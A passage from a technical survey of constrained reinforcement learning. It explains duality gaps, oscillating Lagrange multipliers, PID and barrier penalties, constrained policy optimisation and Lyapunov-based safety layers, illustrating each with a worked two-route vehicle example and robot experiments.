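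A designer can turn this into a usable controller by saving every policy, picking one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. The controller's expected reward and cost then equal the averages over training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this is impractical for neural networks because it requires storing the parameters from every round. Averaging the parameters themselves gives a different policy, whose cost may differ from the average over training.

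Oscillation also occurs when the policy changes gradually. If the vehicle follows the gradients of $L$, $p$ rises at the rate $6-4\lambda$ and $\lambda$ rises at the rate $4p-1$. When $p$ falls back to 0.25, $\lambda$ is at its peak, so $p$ keeps falling. With very small steps, $p$ and $\lambda$ circle around $p=0.25$ and $\lambda=1.5$ without settling.

Slow learning makes the swings larger. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method on their task, in which a robot divides its time between a centre and two outer places. The multiplier for one outer place passed 1, the level at which the robot should stay there, after about 382,000 rollouts (short stretches of experience). The policy did not switch until about 390,000 because the method had to relearn the behaviour. The multiplier kept growing during this delay, which made the temporary violations larger.

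### The zero-gap theorem

The two-route task has no duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the same is true of a broad class of discounted problems with continuous states and actions. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded at each step and that the Slater condition holds, meaning that some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the budget. The slow route meets this condition because its expected cost is 1 below the budget.

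The result is not obvious, because expected reward and cost are neither convex nor concave in the policy. The proof instead considers $P(d)$, the best reward attainable with a budget of $d$. For the two routes, $P(d)=4+1.5d$ up to a budget of 4, and $P(d)=10 beyond that. The slope of 1.5 is the optimal multiplier, so $\lambda$ measures how much reward one more unit of budget adds. A standard theorem of convex analysis gives a zero gap if the Slater condition holds and $P$ is concave, meaning that its graph never lies below the line segment joining any two of its points.

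The best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget. Suppose we average the occupancy measures (the expected visits to each state and action) of the best policies for two budgets. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so the average is the occupancy measure of some policy. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy's reward is the average of the two best rewards, and its cost is at most the average of the two budgets. The best reward for the average budget is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards.

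The argument fails if the vehicle must always make the same choice. Then $P(d)$ is 4 for every budget below 4 and jumps to 10 at a budget of 4, so $P$ is not concave. At a budget of 1 the best reward is 4, but the lowest value of the dual function is still 5.5, so the duality gap is 1.5.

The Slater condition also bounds the optimal multiplier. If some policy has return $R$ and stays $\xi$ below the budget, the optimal multiplier is at most $(P(d)-R)/\xi$. The slow route gives a bound of $(5.5-4)/1=1.5$, which equals the optimal multiplier here. With a budget of 0, no policy could stay below the budget, and every multiplier of at least 1.5 would be optimal.

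### The cost of using a neural network

The theorem covers all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues assume that for every policy there are network parameters that match its action probabilities in every state, with a total difference of at most $\epsilon$. Small differences accumulate over a run, but discounting limits their effect on the occupancy measure to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The dual value then falls below the true optimum by at most

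$$\big(B_0+\lambda_\epsilon B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the constraint signal at each step, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. This form of the bound applies to returns multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts them on the scale of a single step.

The bound is weak for long tasks. With $\gamma=0.99$, signals of at most 1 per step, and a multiplier of 1.5, it equals $250\epsilon$. The network would have to match every action distribution to within 0.0004 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1.

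Common networks for continuous control may not come close to this. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that these networks usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. If the vehicle chooses its route by steering left or right at a fork, a policy with a single bell curve over steering angles cannot go left 25% of the time and right 75% of the time without sometimes steering into the ground between the roads.

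### Why a zero gap does not solve the problem

Computing $D(\lambda)$ requires the best policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$, and Paternain and colleagues note that finding it can be intractable. Their convergence theorem assumes that a reinforcement learning algorithm always finds a policy within a fixed error of the best one.

Even the exact optimal multiplier may not identify a good policy. At $\lambda=1.5$ every share $p$ gives the same score, so maximising the score does not single out $p=0.25$. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this is common. Every policy that solves the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. At least one deterministic policy also maximises it, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimum. Whenever the constrained problem requires randomness, that deterministic policy does not solve it.

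The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues therefore applies to the dual value, not the policy. At $\lambda=1.4$ in the two-route task, the dual value is 5.8, only 0.3 above the optimum, but the corresponding policy uses four times the budget.

They tested the theory on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best policy exactly in each round, and shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step per round. When they forced the agent to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy. The task is a weak test of how the method handles policies that mix behaviours more evenly, because the constraint allows the shorter, unsafe route in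 at most 1% of runs and the best policy therefore behaves almost the same way every time.

### Deterministic policies in continuous spaces

The gap of 1.5 for a vehicle that must not randomise disappears if the state itself is random enough. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) prove that the duality gap is zero for deterministic policies if the problem is non-atomic and some deterministic policy satisfies the constraint with some margin. Non-atomic means that no single state has positive probability, as in the theorem of Feinberg and colleagues.

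The occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set, so the earlier proof does not apply. Rozada and colleagues instead use the set of attainable value pairs, with one value for reward and one for the constraint signal. In a non-atomic problem this set is convex, and deterministic policies attain every pair that random policies attain. In the two-route example, a vehicle that always makes the same choice can attain only two pairs of reward and cost, (4, 0) and (10, 4). With a continuous sensor reading at the start of each run, the vehicle can attain every pair on the line between them by driving fast when the reading is below a suitable threshold.

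The assumption is mild for physical machines, which usually face continuous disturbances such as wind or sensor noise. A simulator that starts every run in exactly the same pose violates it.

### Feedback control of the multiplier

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the multiplier $\lambda$ as the output of a controller meant to hold cost at the budget. The usual update is integral control, since $\lambda$ depends on the accumulated cost above the budget. Integral control reacts late, so $\lambda$ is highest just as cost returns to the budget, and it then pushes cost too far below the budget.

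They add two terms to obtain proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method in engineering. Let $\Delta_k=\hat J_c(\pi_k)-d$ be the current overspend, and let $I_k=[I_{k-1}+\Delta_k]_+$ be the accumulated overspend. The new multiplier is

$$\lambda=\Big[K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\big[\hat J_c(\pi_k)-\hat J_c(\pi_{k-1})\big]_+\Big]_+ .$$

The proportional term, with strength $K_P$, responds immediately to the size of the violation. The derivative term, with strength $K_D$, increases the penalty when cost is rising, even before the policy reaches the limit, and is zero when cost is falling. Setting $K_P=K_D=0$ gives the usual method.

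The effect is easy to calculate for a vehicle that follows the gradient of $L$. With proportional and integral control, and away from the limits on $p$ and $\lambda$, the share of fast runs obeys

$$\ddot p+16K_P\,\dot p+16K_I\,(p-0.25)=0,$$

where dots denote rates of change during training. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, and $K_P$ is the friction. Without it the share swings around 0.25 forever. With it the swings die out, and once $K_P$ reaches $\tfrac12\sqrt{K_I}$ there are none. But if the learner jumps to the exact best policy in every round, no controller can hold it at 25%, since no value of $\lambda$ makes that policy the only best one.

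Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur cost for touching hazards. The hardest tasks used Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. With integral control alone, cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most tasks. Adding a proportional term with $K_P=1$ damped the oscillations in one Doggo task with cost limits from 50 to 200 per run, and reward stayed high.

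A larger $K_I$ also suppressed the oscillations but lowered reward. At $K_I=0.1$ the multiplier swung so sharply that many policy updates optimized only cost or only reward. In a second Doggo task with a limit of 50, proportional control removed most oscillations for $K_I$ above 0.0001 and kept returns fairly high for $K_I$ below 0.1. $K_I$ could therefore vary by a factor of about 1,000 and still work, which matters because every attempt at tuning by trial and error incurs violations.

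The right controller settings still depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the optimal multiplier by ten, and a controller with the same settings takes longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. In a task with a simple point-shaped robot, learning was then almost identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

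### Regularised methods whose last policy converges

PID control damps the oscillations in practice, but Stooke and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of its effects to future work. Rozada and colleagues do prove convergence of the last policy, for a method that changes the Lagrangian itself. They subtract a small penalty on large actions and add a small term in $\lambda^2$:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=L(\pi,\lambda)-\frac{\tau}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|a_t\|^2\Big]+\frac{\tau}{2}\lambda^2 .$$

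In each round, the new action in every state maximises the estimated advantage over the current policy minus a penalty for moving far from the current action. A gradient step updates the multiplier at the same time.

The extra terms break the tie between policies but shift the solution slightly. A similar change to the two-route task subtracts $\tfrac{\tau}{2}p^2$ and adds $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lambda^2$. With $\tau=0.1$, the vehicle settles at $p\approx0.287$, with an expected cost of 1.15. With $\tau=0.01$, it settles at $p\approx0.254$, with an expected cost of 1.015, but the oscillations take ten times as long to fade. A designer could offset the excess cost by training with a slightly smaller budget.

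Rozada and colleagues prove that, in favourable problems, the last policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ after on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about 64 times as many rounds. When the algorithm has to estimate values from simulated runs, it needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-18}$ runs, so halving the error takes about 260,000 times as many. They describe this as the first such result for continuous spaces and expect that others can improve it.

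The proof also requires the value of an action to be a concave function of the action, at least after adding a penalty on large actions. This holds for linear systems with quadratic penalties, where an action halfway between two good ones is also good. It fails at the fork, where the steering angles between the two good ones are bad. A strong enough penalty on large actions can restore concavity, but it leaves a permanent error. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the solution requires two distinct behaviours, which is also where oscillation is hardest to avoid.

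In their experiments, an agent had to reach a target while limiting its speed, and a second controller had to slow a simulated fluid while limiting its total effort. In both tasks, the regularised method's oscillations faded and it settled on policies within the limits. A dual method without regularisation earned similar reward on average, but it kept oscillating and its last policy broke the constraint.

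### The multiplier as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and make it part of the controller. During training, they give the policy $\lambda$ as an extra input and sample many values, so the policy learns the best behaviour for each. After training, they keep updating $\lambda$ from the measured constraint signals, and the robot switches behaviour when $\lambda$ crosses a threshold. In the two-route task, this gives the four-round cycle described above, with one round of fast driving.

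Switching is immediate because the policy has already learned both behaviours. On the task with the centre and two outer places, the robot changed behaviour in the same rollout that the multiplier passed 1, whereas the ordinary primal-dual method had taken about 8,000 rollouts. The long-run average provably meets every requirement with probability 1, and the expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The theorem covers long-run averages, not discounted totals.

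They also tested the method in a continuous square with four regions, in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, respectively. After a million training iterations, they ran the agent 100 times for 200,000 steps, and every run met all four requirements. These requirements left half of the agent's time free, but the test included no other reward, so it does not show how much reward the method gives up.

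The guarantee also allows large violations at the start. With $\lambda=0$ and $\eta=0.2$, the vehicle drives fast in each of the first three rounds, before the multiplier is high enough to slow it down. Later slow rounds bring down the average, but this is little use if an early accident destroys the vehicle. Starting at $\lambda=1.8$ would avoid these early fast rounds.

### Underestimated cost in off-policy learning

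All these methods depend on an accurate estimate of cost, which is hardest to get in off-policy learning. Off-policy algorithms reuse data from earlier policies, so they need much less experience on a real machine. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these algorithms also tend to underestimate cost.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost leads to underestimation when the estimates are noisy. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 4, and the cost critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 3 or 5. The lower of the two estimates is 3 three-quarters of the time and 5 otherwise, so it averages 3.5. The critic then uses such estimates as training targets for earlier states, so the error can build up along a trajectory.

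An error of this kind does more harm in the cost critic than in the reward critic. A policy can improve with inaccurate reward estimates as long as they rank the actions correctly, but the multiplier update compares the estimated cost with a fixed budget. If the budget is 1, the true cost is 1.1, and the estimate is 0.9, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

Wu and colleagues correct the bias by training several cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights. They use the mean of the estimates plus $k$ times their standard deviation. The critics disagree most where data are scarce, so the policy avoids actions whose cost is uncertain. To reduce oscillation, they also add a quadratic penalty with strength $\kappa$, which makes the effective weight on cost

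$$\tilde\lambda=\big[\lambda+\kappa\,(\hat J_c-d)\big]_+ .$$

The added term is proportional to the current overspend, so it acts like the proportional term in PID control. As the policy stabilizes, new data accumulate around it, the critics' estimates move closer together, and the safety margin shrinks.

In simulated robot tasks, the method learned faster than three other off-policy methods and violated the limits less during training. With $k=0$ it violated them much more often, and in two tasks it never found a policy within the limit. The oscillations were severe without the quadratic penalty, but too strong a penalty made reward grow more slowly.

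Wu and colleagues also applied the method to automatic bidding on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. They aimed to maximise the advertisers' total payments while meeting each one's target for return on investment. The policy could change only once a week, after 51.2 million new records. The table compares the method with an off-policy method that uses a PID multiplier. Payments are in normalised units.

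| Week | PID multiplier: payments | PID multiplier: violation rate | Wu and colleagues: payments | Wu and colleagues: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 32.3% | 656 | 30.6% |
| 2 | 105 | 25.8% | 373 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 30 | 23.1% | 209 | 18.2% |
| 4 | 58 | 23.1% | 226 | 17.3% |

Over the four weeks, total payments were 2.6 times those with the PID multiplier and about twice those with the best other method. But in the last week the violation rate was still 17%, and payments were about a third of their first-week level. That violation rate may be tolerable in advertising but would not be for a robot near people.

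### Penalties before the limit

A multiplier that starts at 0 imposes no penalty until the policy has exceeded its cost budget. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, instead use a barrier, a penalty that grows as expected cost approaches the budget. Once a Lagrangian multiplier is positive, it penalises cost whether or not the policy is over budget, so their general description of Lagrangian methods as acting only after a violation holds only while the multiplier is 0.

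The barrier is a logarithm of the unspent budget, with a straight line in place of the curve near and beyond the limit, where the logarithm would become infinite. Its slope acts as a multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{barrier}}=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\omega\,(d-J_c)},\ \omega\Big\}\ \text{ when } J_c<d,\qquad \lambda_{\text{barrier}}=\omega\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

A larger $\omega$ gives a sharper barrier. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, this weight depends only on the current margin and not on past overspending.

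For the two routes, the barrier gives a single best policy. With $\omega=10$, the weight reaches 1.5, the value at which the routes tie, when the unspent budget is 0.067. The vehicle settles at $p=0.233$, with an expected cost of 0.933 and a reward of 5.4. The loss of 0.1 equals $1/\omega$, which is the bound Yang and colleagues prove for one constraint, apart from an extra term for the exploration bonus they add near the limit.

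A sharper barrier wastes less reward but is more sensitive to noise. At the settled policy with $\omega=10$, a cost estimate that is 0.1 too high raises the weight from 1.5 to 10, while one that is 0.1 too low cuts it to 0.6. Errors of this size are typical even when averaging over 1,000 runs, because each run's cost is either 0 or 10.

Yang and colleagues trained each of four simulated walking robots six times under speed limits. The table compares the barrier with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. Both methods also limit how far each update can move the policy. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the mean cost.

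| Robot | Budget | Multiplier: return | Multiplier: cost | Barrier: return | Barrier: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,307 | 260 ± 40 | 1,342 | 240 ± 3 |
| Walker2d | 333 | 2,786 | 296 ± 61 | 3,573 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,444 | 467 ± 110 | 3,752 | 448 ± 9 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,303 | 515 ± 294 | 3,747 | 432 ± 16 |

The barrier kept mean cost within the budget for all four robots, with each confidence interval entirely below the limit. With the ordinary multiplier, mean cost exceeded the budget for three of the four. The barrier also gave higher average returns, though the two methods' confidence intervals for returns overlap for all four robots. The comparison did not include a PID multiplier, which targets the same oscillations, so it does not show whether the barrier is better than a well-tuned PID multiplier.

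Yang and colleagues also claim that, in any CMDP and from any starting policy, the total violation during training is lower than with Lagrangian methods by an amount that grows without limit. This cannot be true in general, because if the budget is so loose that no policy can exceed it, both methods have zero violation.

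## Keeping every policy update within the budget

With a Lagrangian method, policies may go far over the budget during training, as the vehicle's did in its first three rounds. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real factory arm could damage itself or injure someone while training this way. Some algorithms therefore aim to keep the expected cost of every policy during training at or below $d$. The limit still applies to the average over runs, so a single run can exceed it.

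Such an algorithm has to predict the next policy's constraint violations from runs of the current policy, because trying out the next policy to measure them would itself be unsafe.

### Predicting the cost of the next policy

When a controller switches from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$, its expected cost changes by

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

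The cost advantage $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra cost expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from $s$. The states come from $\rho_{\pi'}$, the new policy's discounted state-visit distribution, normalized to sum to 1. A cost critic can estimate the advantages from existing data, but $\rho_{\pi'}$ is unknown until the new policy runs.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the states visited by the current policy in place of those the new policy would visit, and keeps the two policies close together so that the states they visit cannot differ much. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow and colleagues) limits the advantage in every state, so it does not matter which states the new policy visits.

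### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a 2015 method that improves a policy in small steps. Each CPO update approximately solves

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\quad & J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\\ & \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .\end{aligned}$$

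The objective is a surrogate for the gain in reward, and the cost constraint uses the same kind of surrogate for the new policy's expected cost. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the action probabilities of the new and current policies differ, averaged over the states the current policy visits. The policies within a divergence of $\delta$ form the trust region.

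Suppose the vehicle initially takes the fast route in 10% of runs, with $\delta=0.01$ and exact estimates. The trust region lets this share rise to 14.5% and then to 19.7%. At the third update it would allow 25.5%, but the cost constraint stops the increase at 25%, where the share stays. No policy in the sequence exceeds the budget. The vehicle also doesn't switch back and forth as it does with a multiplier, because each update enforces the limit directly instead of penalizing cost.

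This result is weaker when the expected cost is estimated from a finite number of runs. Suppose the true expected cost at a share of 25% is 1, but the estimate is 0.9, a typical error even with 1,000 runs. The next update then raises the share to 27.5%, and the true expected cost rises to 1.1.

For a neural network with parameters $\theta$, CPO replaces the two surrogates with linear functions and the divergence with a quadratic one. The change in parameters, $\Delta$, then solves

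$$\max_{\Delta}\ g_r^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+g_c^{\top}\Delta\le d,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta\le\delta ,$$

where $g_r$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $F$ contains the second derivatives of the divergence. With one budget, this problem has a closed-form solution. Its Lagrange multipliers are new at every update, whereas a primal-dual method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next. Because the linear and quadratic approximations may be wrong, CPO then shortens the step until sampled estimates of the original constraints hold.

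If the current policy is so far over budget that no policy in the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint, CPO ignores reward and takes a recovery step that only lowers cost:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_c^{\top}F^{-1}g_c}}\;F^{-1}g_c .$$

If the vehicle started with a fast share of 50%, recovery steps would lower it to 43%, 36% and 29%, and an ordinary update would then lower it to 25%. The first four of these policies exceed the budget, so the method needs a feasible starting policy to keep training safe throughout.

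### The worst-case bound

Even with exact advantages, the cost surrogate has an error because it uses the current policy's visits. Achiam and colleagues bound this error by combining two facts. The total difference between the two visit distributions is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average difference in action probabilities, and that average is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ inside the trust region. The next policy therefore satisfies

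$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage.

With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_c=0.1$, the permitted excess is $0.1414\times0.99\times0.1/0.0001$, or about 140. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted cost of a run cannot exceed 100, so the bound holds for every policy, even one that violates the safety rule at every step. Reducing the excess to 1 with the same $\epsilon_c$ would require a $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller. Smaller steps usually shrink $\epsilon_c$ too, but the trust region does not guarantee this, because it limits only the average change over states, while $\epsilon_c$ depends on the worst state.

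The bound is much more useful for short tasks. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the other values unchanged, the excess is 1.3 out of a possible 10. The excess is zero in a task with a single decision, such as the choice between the two routes.

Achiam and colleagues also give a stricter update that adds the error bound to the predicted cost before comparing it with the budget $d$. If all quantities are exact and the initial policy is within the budget, every later policy is too. But for discount factors near 1, the added term is so large that the policy would hardly change, so they use the trust region instead and accept that the constraint is only approximately satisfied.

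Two papers from 2026 apply CPO's step to limits on quantities other than the mean cost. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the expected-cost constraint with one based on a quantile of the cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a constraint named after Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large value using only the mean and variance. This bound can be very loose. If the vehicle had to use it to guarantee that at most 5% of runs cost more than 1, it could take the fast route in only 0.13% of runs, although taking it in 12.5% would meet the same limit. The paper's worst-case bounds also contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and, like CPO's, leave out errors in the estimated advantages.

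### The first tests of CPO

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, a robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower region. In Gather, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with 102 state coordinates and 10 action coordinates. The primal-dual baseline used the same trust-region updates as CPO.

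CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In the Circle task with the ant, its cost stayed near the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose too quickly for the multiplier to keep up. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limit but greatly reduced its reward.

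In all tasks except Gather with the point mass, Achiam and colleagues built a safety margin into the cost by adding an estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. They compared the methods on this enlarged cost. The margin almost entirely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Without it, the true cost was still close to the limit but exceeded it more often.

### A cost condition at every state

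In control theory, a Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that does not increase as the system runs, and engineers use it to prove stability. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapts the idea to CMDPs with a finite number of actions, and Chow and colleagues extend it to continuous actions. Their function $L(s)$ serves as an allowance for the cost still to come from state $s$. It must satisfy

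$$L(s_0)\le d\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[c(s,a)+\gamma L(s')\big]\le L(s)\ \text{ for every state } s,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $s'$ the next state. The allowance at the start covers the expected cost of the first step plus the discounted allowance at the next state, which in turn covers the second step and everything after it. Following this chain to the end of the run shows that the expected total cost is at most $L(s_0)$, and so at most $d$. One limit on the whole run has become a condition that the controller can check state by state.

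To construct $L$, the algorithm takes the current policy as a baseline and spreads the unspent budget evenly over the steps. The slack for each step is

$$\ell=(1-\gamma)\,\big(d-J_c(\pi_k)\big).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ is there because a constant amount $\ell$ at every step has a discounted total of $\ell/(1-\gamma)$. The allowance $L(s)$ is then the baseline's expected cost from $s$ plus $\ell/(1-\gamma)$, and the condition on a new policy simplifies to

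$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le \ell\quad\text{for every state } s .$$

The formula for the change in cost implies that a policy meeting this condition exceeds the baseline's cost by at most $\ell/(1-\gamma)$, which is exactly the unused budget. With exact advantages, this holds no matter how far the new policy is from the old one, and there is no excess term like CPO's 140.

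But splitting the budget evenly can make learning slow. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, the budget is 1 and the baseline has no cost, so the slack is 0.01. If only the first decision of each run is risky, an update can add just 0.01 to the expected cost of that decision, even though none of the budget has been used. The next update can add 0.0099, and it takes 69 updates to use half the budget. The condition may also rule out the best policy. Chow and colleagues can guarantee that the best policy is still allowed only if the baseline is already close enough to an optimal policy, which is hard to verify.

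### Projecting the parameters

A continuous problem has infinitely many states, and so infinitely many conditions. Chow and colleagues' parameter projection linearises these conditions in the network's parameters and finds the best step that satisfies them. They make this practical by replacing the condition at every state with its average over sampled states.

The constraint on the average is the same cost constraint that CPO uses, so CPO without its line search is a special case of parameter projection. In the example with one risky decision, averaging removes the delay. The first state accounts for 1% of the discounted visits, so an advantage of 1 there adds only 0.01 to the average, and a single update could use the whole budget if the trust region allowed it. However, averaging also removes the guarantee that held for steps of any size, because the new policy may visit high-advantage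 states more often than the old one did.

### Projecting the actions

The other approach corrects each action instead of the parameters. It uses a safety layer, a final stage of the policy network that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Dalal and colleagues introduced the safety layer in 2018 for limits on single steps. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extended it to limits on whole runs by using the Lyapunov condition to test whether an action is safe.

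Let $a_\theta$ be the action that the network proposes and $a_B$ the baseline's action in the same state. The designer can mix the two, with a weight $\eta$ on the baseline, to get $\bar a=(1-\eta)a_\theta+\eta a_B$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the expected future cost with respect to the action, taken at $a_B$. The layer moves $\bar a$ as little as possible to satisfy the linearised condition $g^{\top}(a-a_B)\le\ell$, and the result is

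$$a=\bar a-\left[\frac{g^{\top}(\bar a-a_B)-\ell}{g^{\top}g}\right]_+ g .$$

Suppose the network proposes a motor command of 0.8 and the baseline would choose 0.5. The gradient is 0.1, the slack is 0.01 and there is no mixing. The proposal would add $0.1\times0.3=0.03$ to the expected cost, which is 0.02 over the slack. Dividing 0.02 by $0.1^2$ gives 2, so the layer subtracts $2\times0.1$ and the final command is 0.6. That command adds $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, which equals the slack. A proposal of 0.55 would have passed through unchanged.

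This formula takes little computation and is differentiable almost everywhere, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the network and the layer together. It also works with off-policy algorithms, whereas CPO needs fresh runs of the current policy for each update.

### What the Lyapunov guarantee assumes

The argument requires a baseline within the budget. If the baseline's expected cost is 1.5 and the budget is 1, the slack at $\gamma=0.99$ is −0.005, and the new policy would have to lower the expected cost in every state, which may be impossible where the cost is already zero. Chow and colleagues then use a safeguard like CPO's recovery step, which follows the cost gradient downwards until the policy is feasible again. Training can also start from an infeasible policy with a temporarily larger budget, but the policy may exceed the original limit during that time.

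The critic must also be exact. If the true gradient in the example were 0.2 and the critic's estimate were 0.1, the command of 0.6 would add 0.02 to the expected cost, twice the slack. With an error of this size in every state, the total could rise by 2 when only 1 remained in the budget.

The safety layer treats cost as a linear function of the action. If the true increase in cost were $0.1(a-0.5)+2(a-0.5)^2$, the gradient at 0.5 would still be 0.1 and the layer would still output 0.6, but this action would add 0.03 to the cost instead of the predicted 0.01. The error is smaller when the action changes less, which is one reason to mix in the baseline's action.

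Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms have no provable safety guarantee when they use function approximation. They suggest training with a budget slightly below the real one, which leaves room for errors but does not limit their size.

### Simulated robots and an office robot

Chow and colleagues tested both projections on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They combined each projection with two standard algorithms: deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which is off-policy, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses fresh data and limits the size of each update.

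| Task | Source of cost | Steps per run | Budget (DDPG / PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | 1 for each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 / 50 |
| Point-Circle | 1 for each step more than 2.5 from the centre line | 65 | 7 / 7 |
| Point-Gather | 1 for each bomb collected | 15 | 4 / 2 |
| Ant-Gather | 1 for each bomb collected | up to 500 | 10 / 5 |

Over ten random seeds, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the budget and kept it fairly stable. Unconstrained DDPG and PPO exceeded the budget, and a Lagrangian method oscillated around it. Action projection often learned faster and violated the budget less than parameter projection. Chow and colleagues attribute this to less conservative updates, although action projection applies its condition at every state, which is in principle stricter than parameter projection's condition on the average. The DDPG versions usually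 learned faster, but the PPO versions kept to the budget better, because DDPG reuses old data that no longer matched the states the current policy visited.

The comparison with CPO is indirect because the baseline was the paper's own PPO version of parameter projection, without CPO's line search. The budgets were also loose, allowing the cheetah to break its speed limit in a quarter of its steps.

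They then trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach goals outside its field of view without a map. It received noisy distance readings from a laser scanner and chose its forward and turning speeds five times per second. The training area measured 22 by 18 metres, with goals 5 to 10 metres away. The impact energy of collisions counted against a budget of 100, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal before it used up the budget.

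The Lyapunov methods had higher success rates than unconstrained DDPG and the Lagrangian method, but every method, including the Lyapunov ones, settled at an average cost above the budget. Chow and colleagues suggest that the budget was too strict, and also point to approximation errors and randomness in the task. In a larger building of 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away, success rates fell for all methods as the goals got farther away, but the Lyapunov methods still had higher success rates and lower costs than the others.

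The last test ran the policy trained with action projection on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and can reach 7 kilometres per hour. The robot travelled 500 metres through an office while performing each of twelve tasks five times. It avoided furniture and people who crossed its path, and stopped when it could not find a clear way through. It also wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. No other method was tested on the real robot. All the learning happened in the simulator, so the test is evidence about the finished policy and not about safety during training. Even sixty trips without a collision would be consistent with a collision rate of nearly 5% per trip.

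### First-order updates

CPO has to work with the large matrix $F$ at every update. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid this by solving CPO's problem for the action probabilities before they consider the network. From a feasible policy $\pi_k$, the best update has the form

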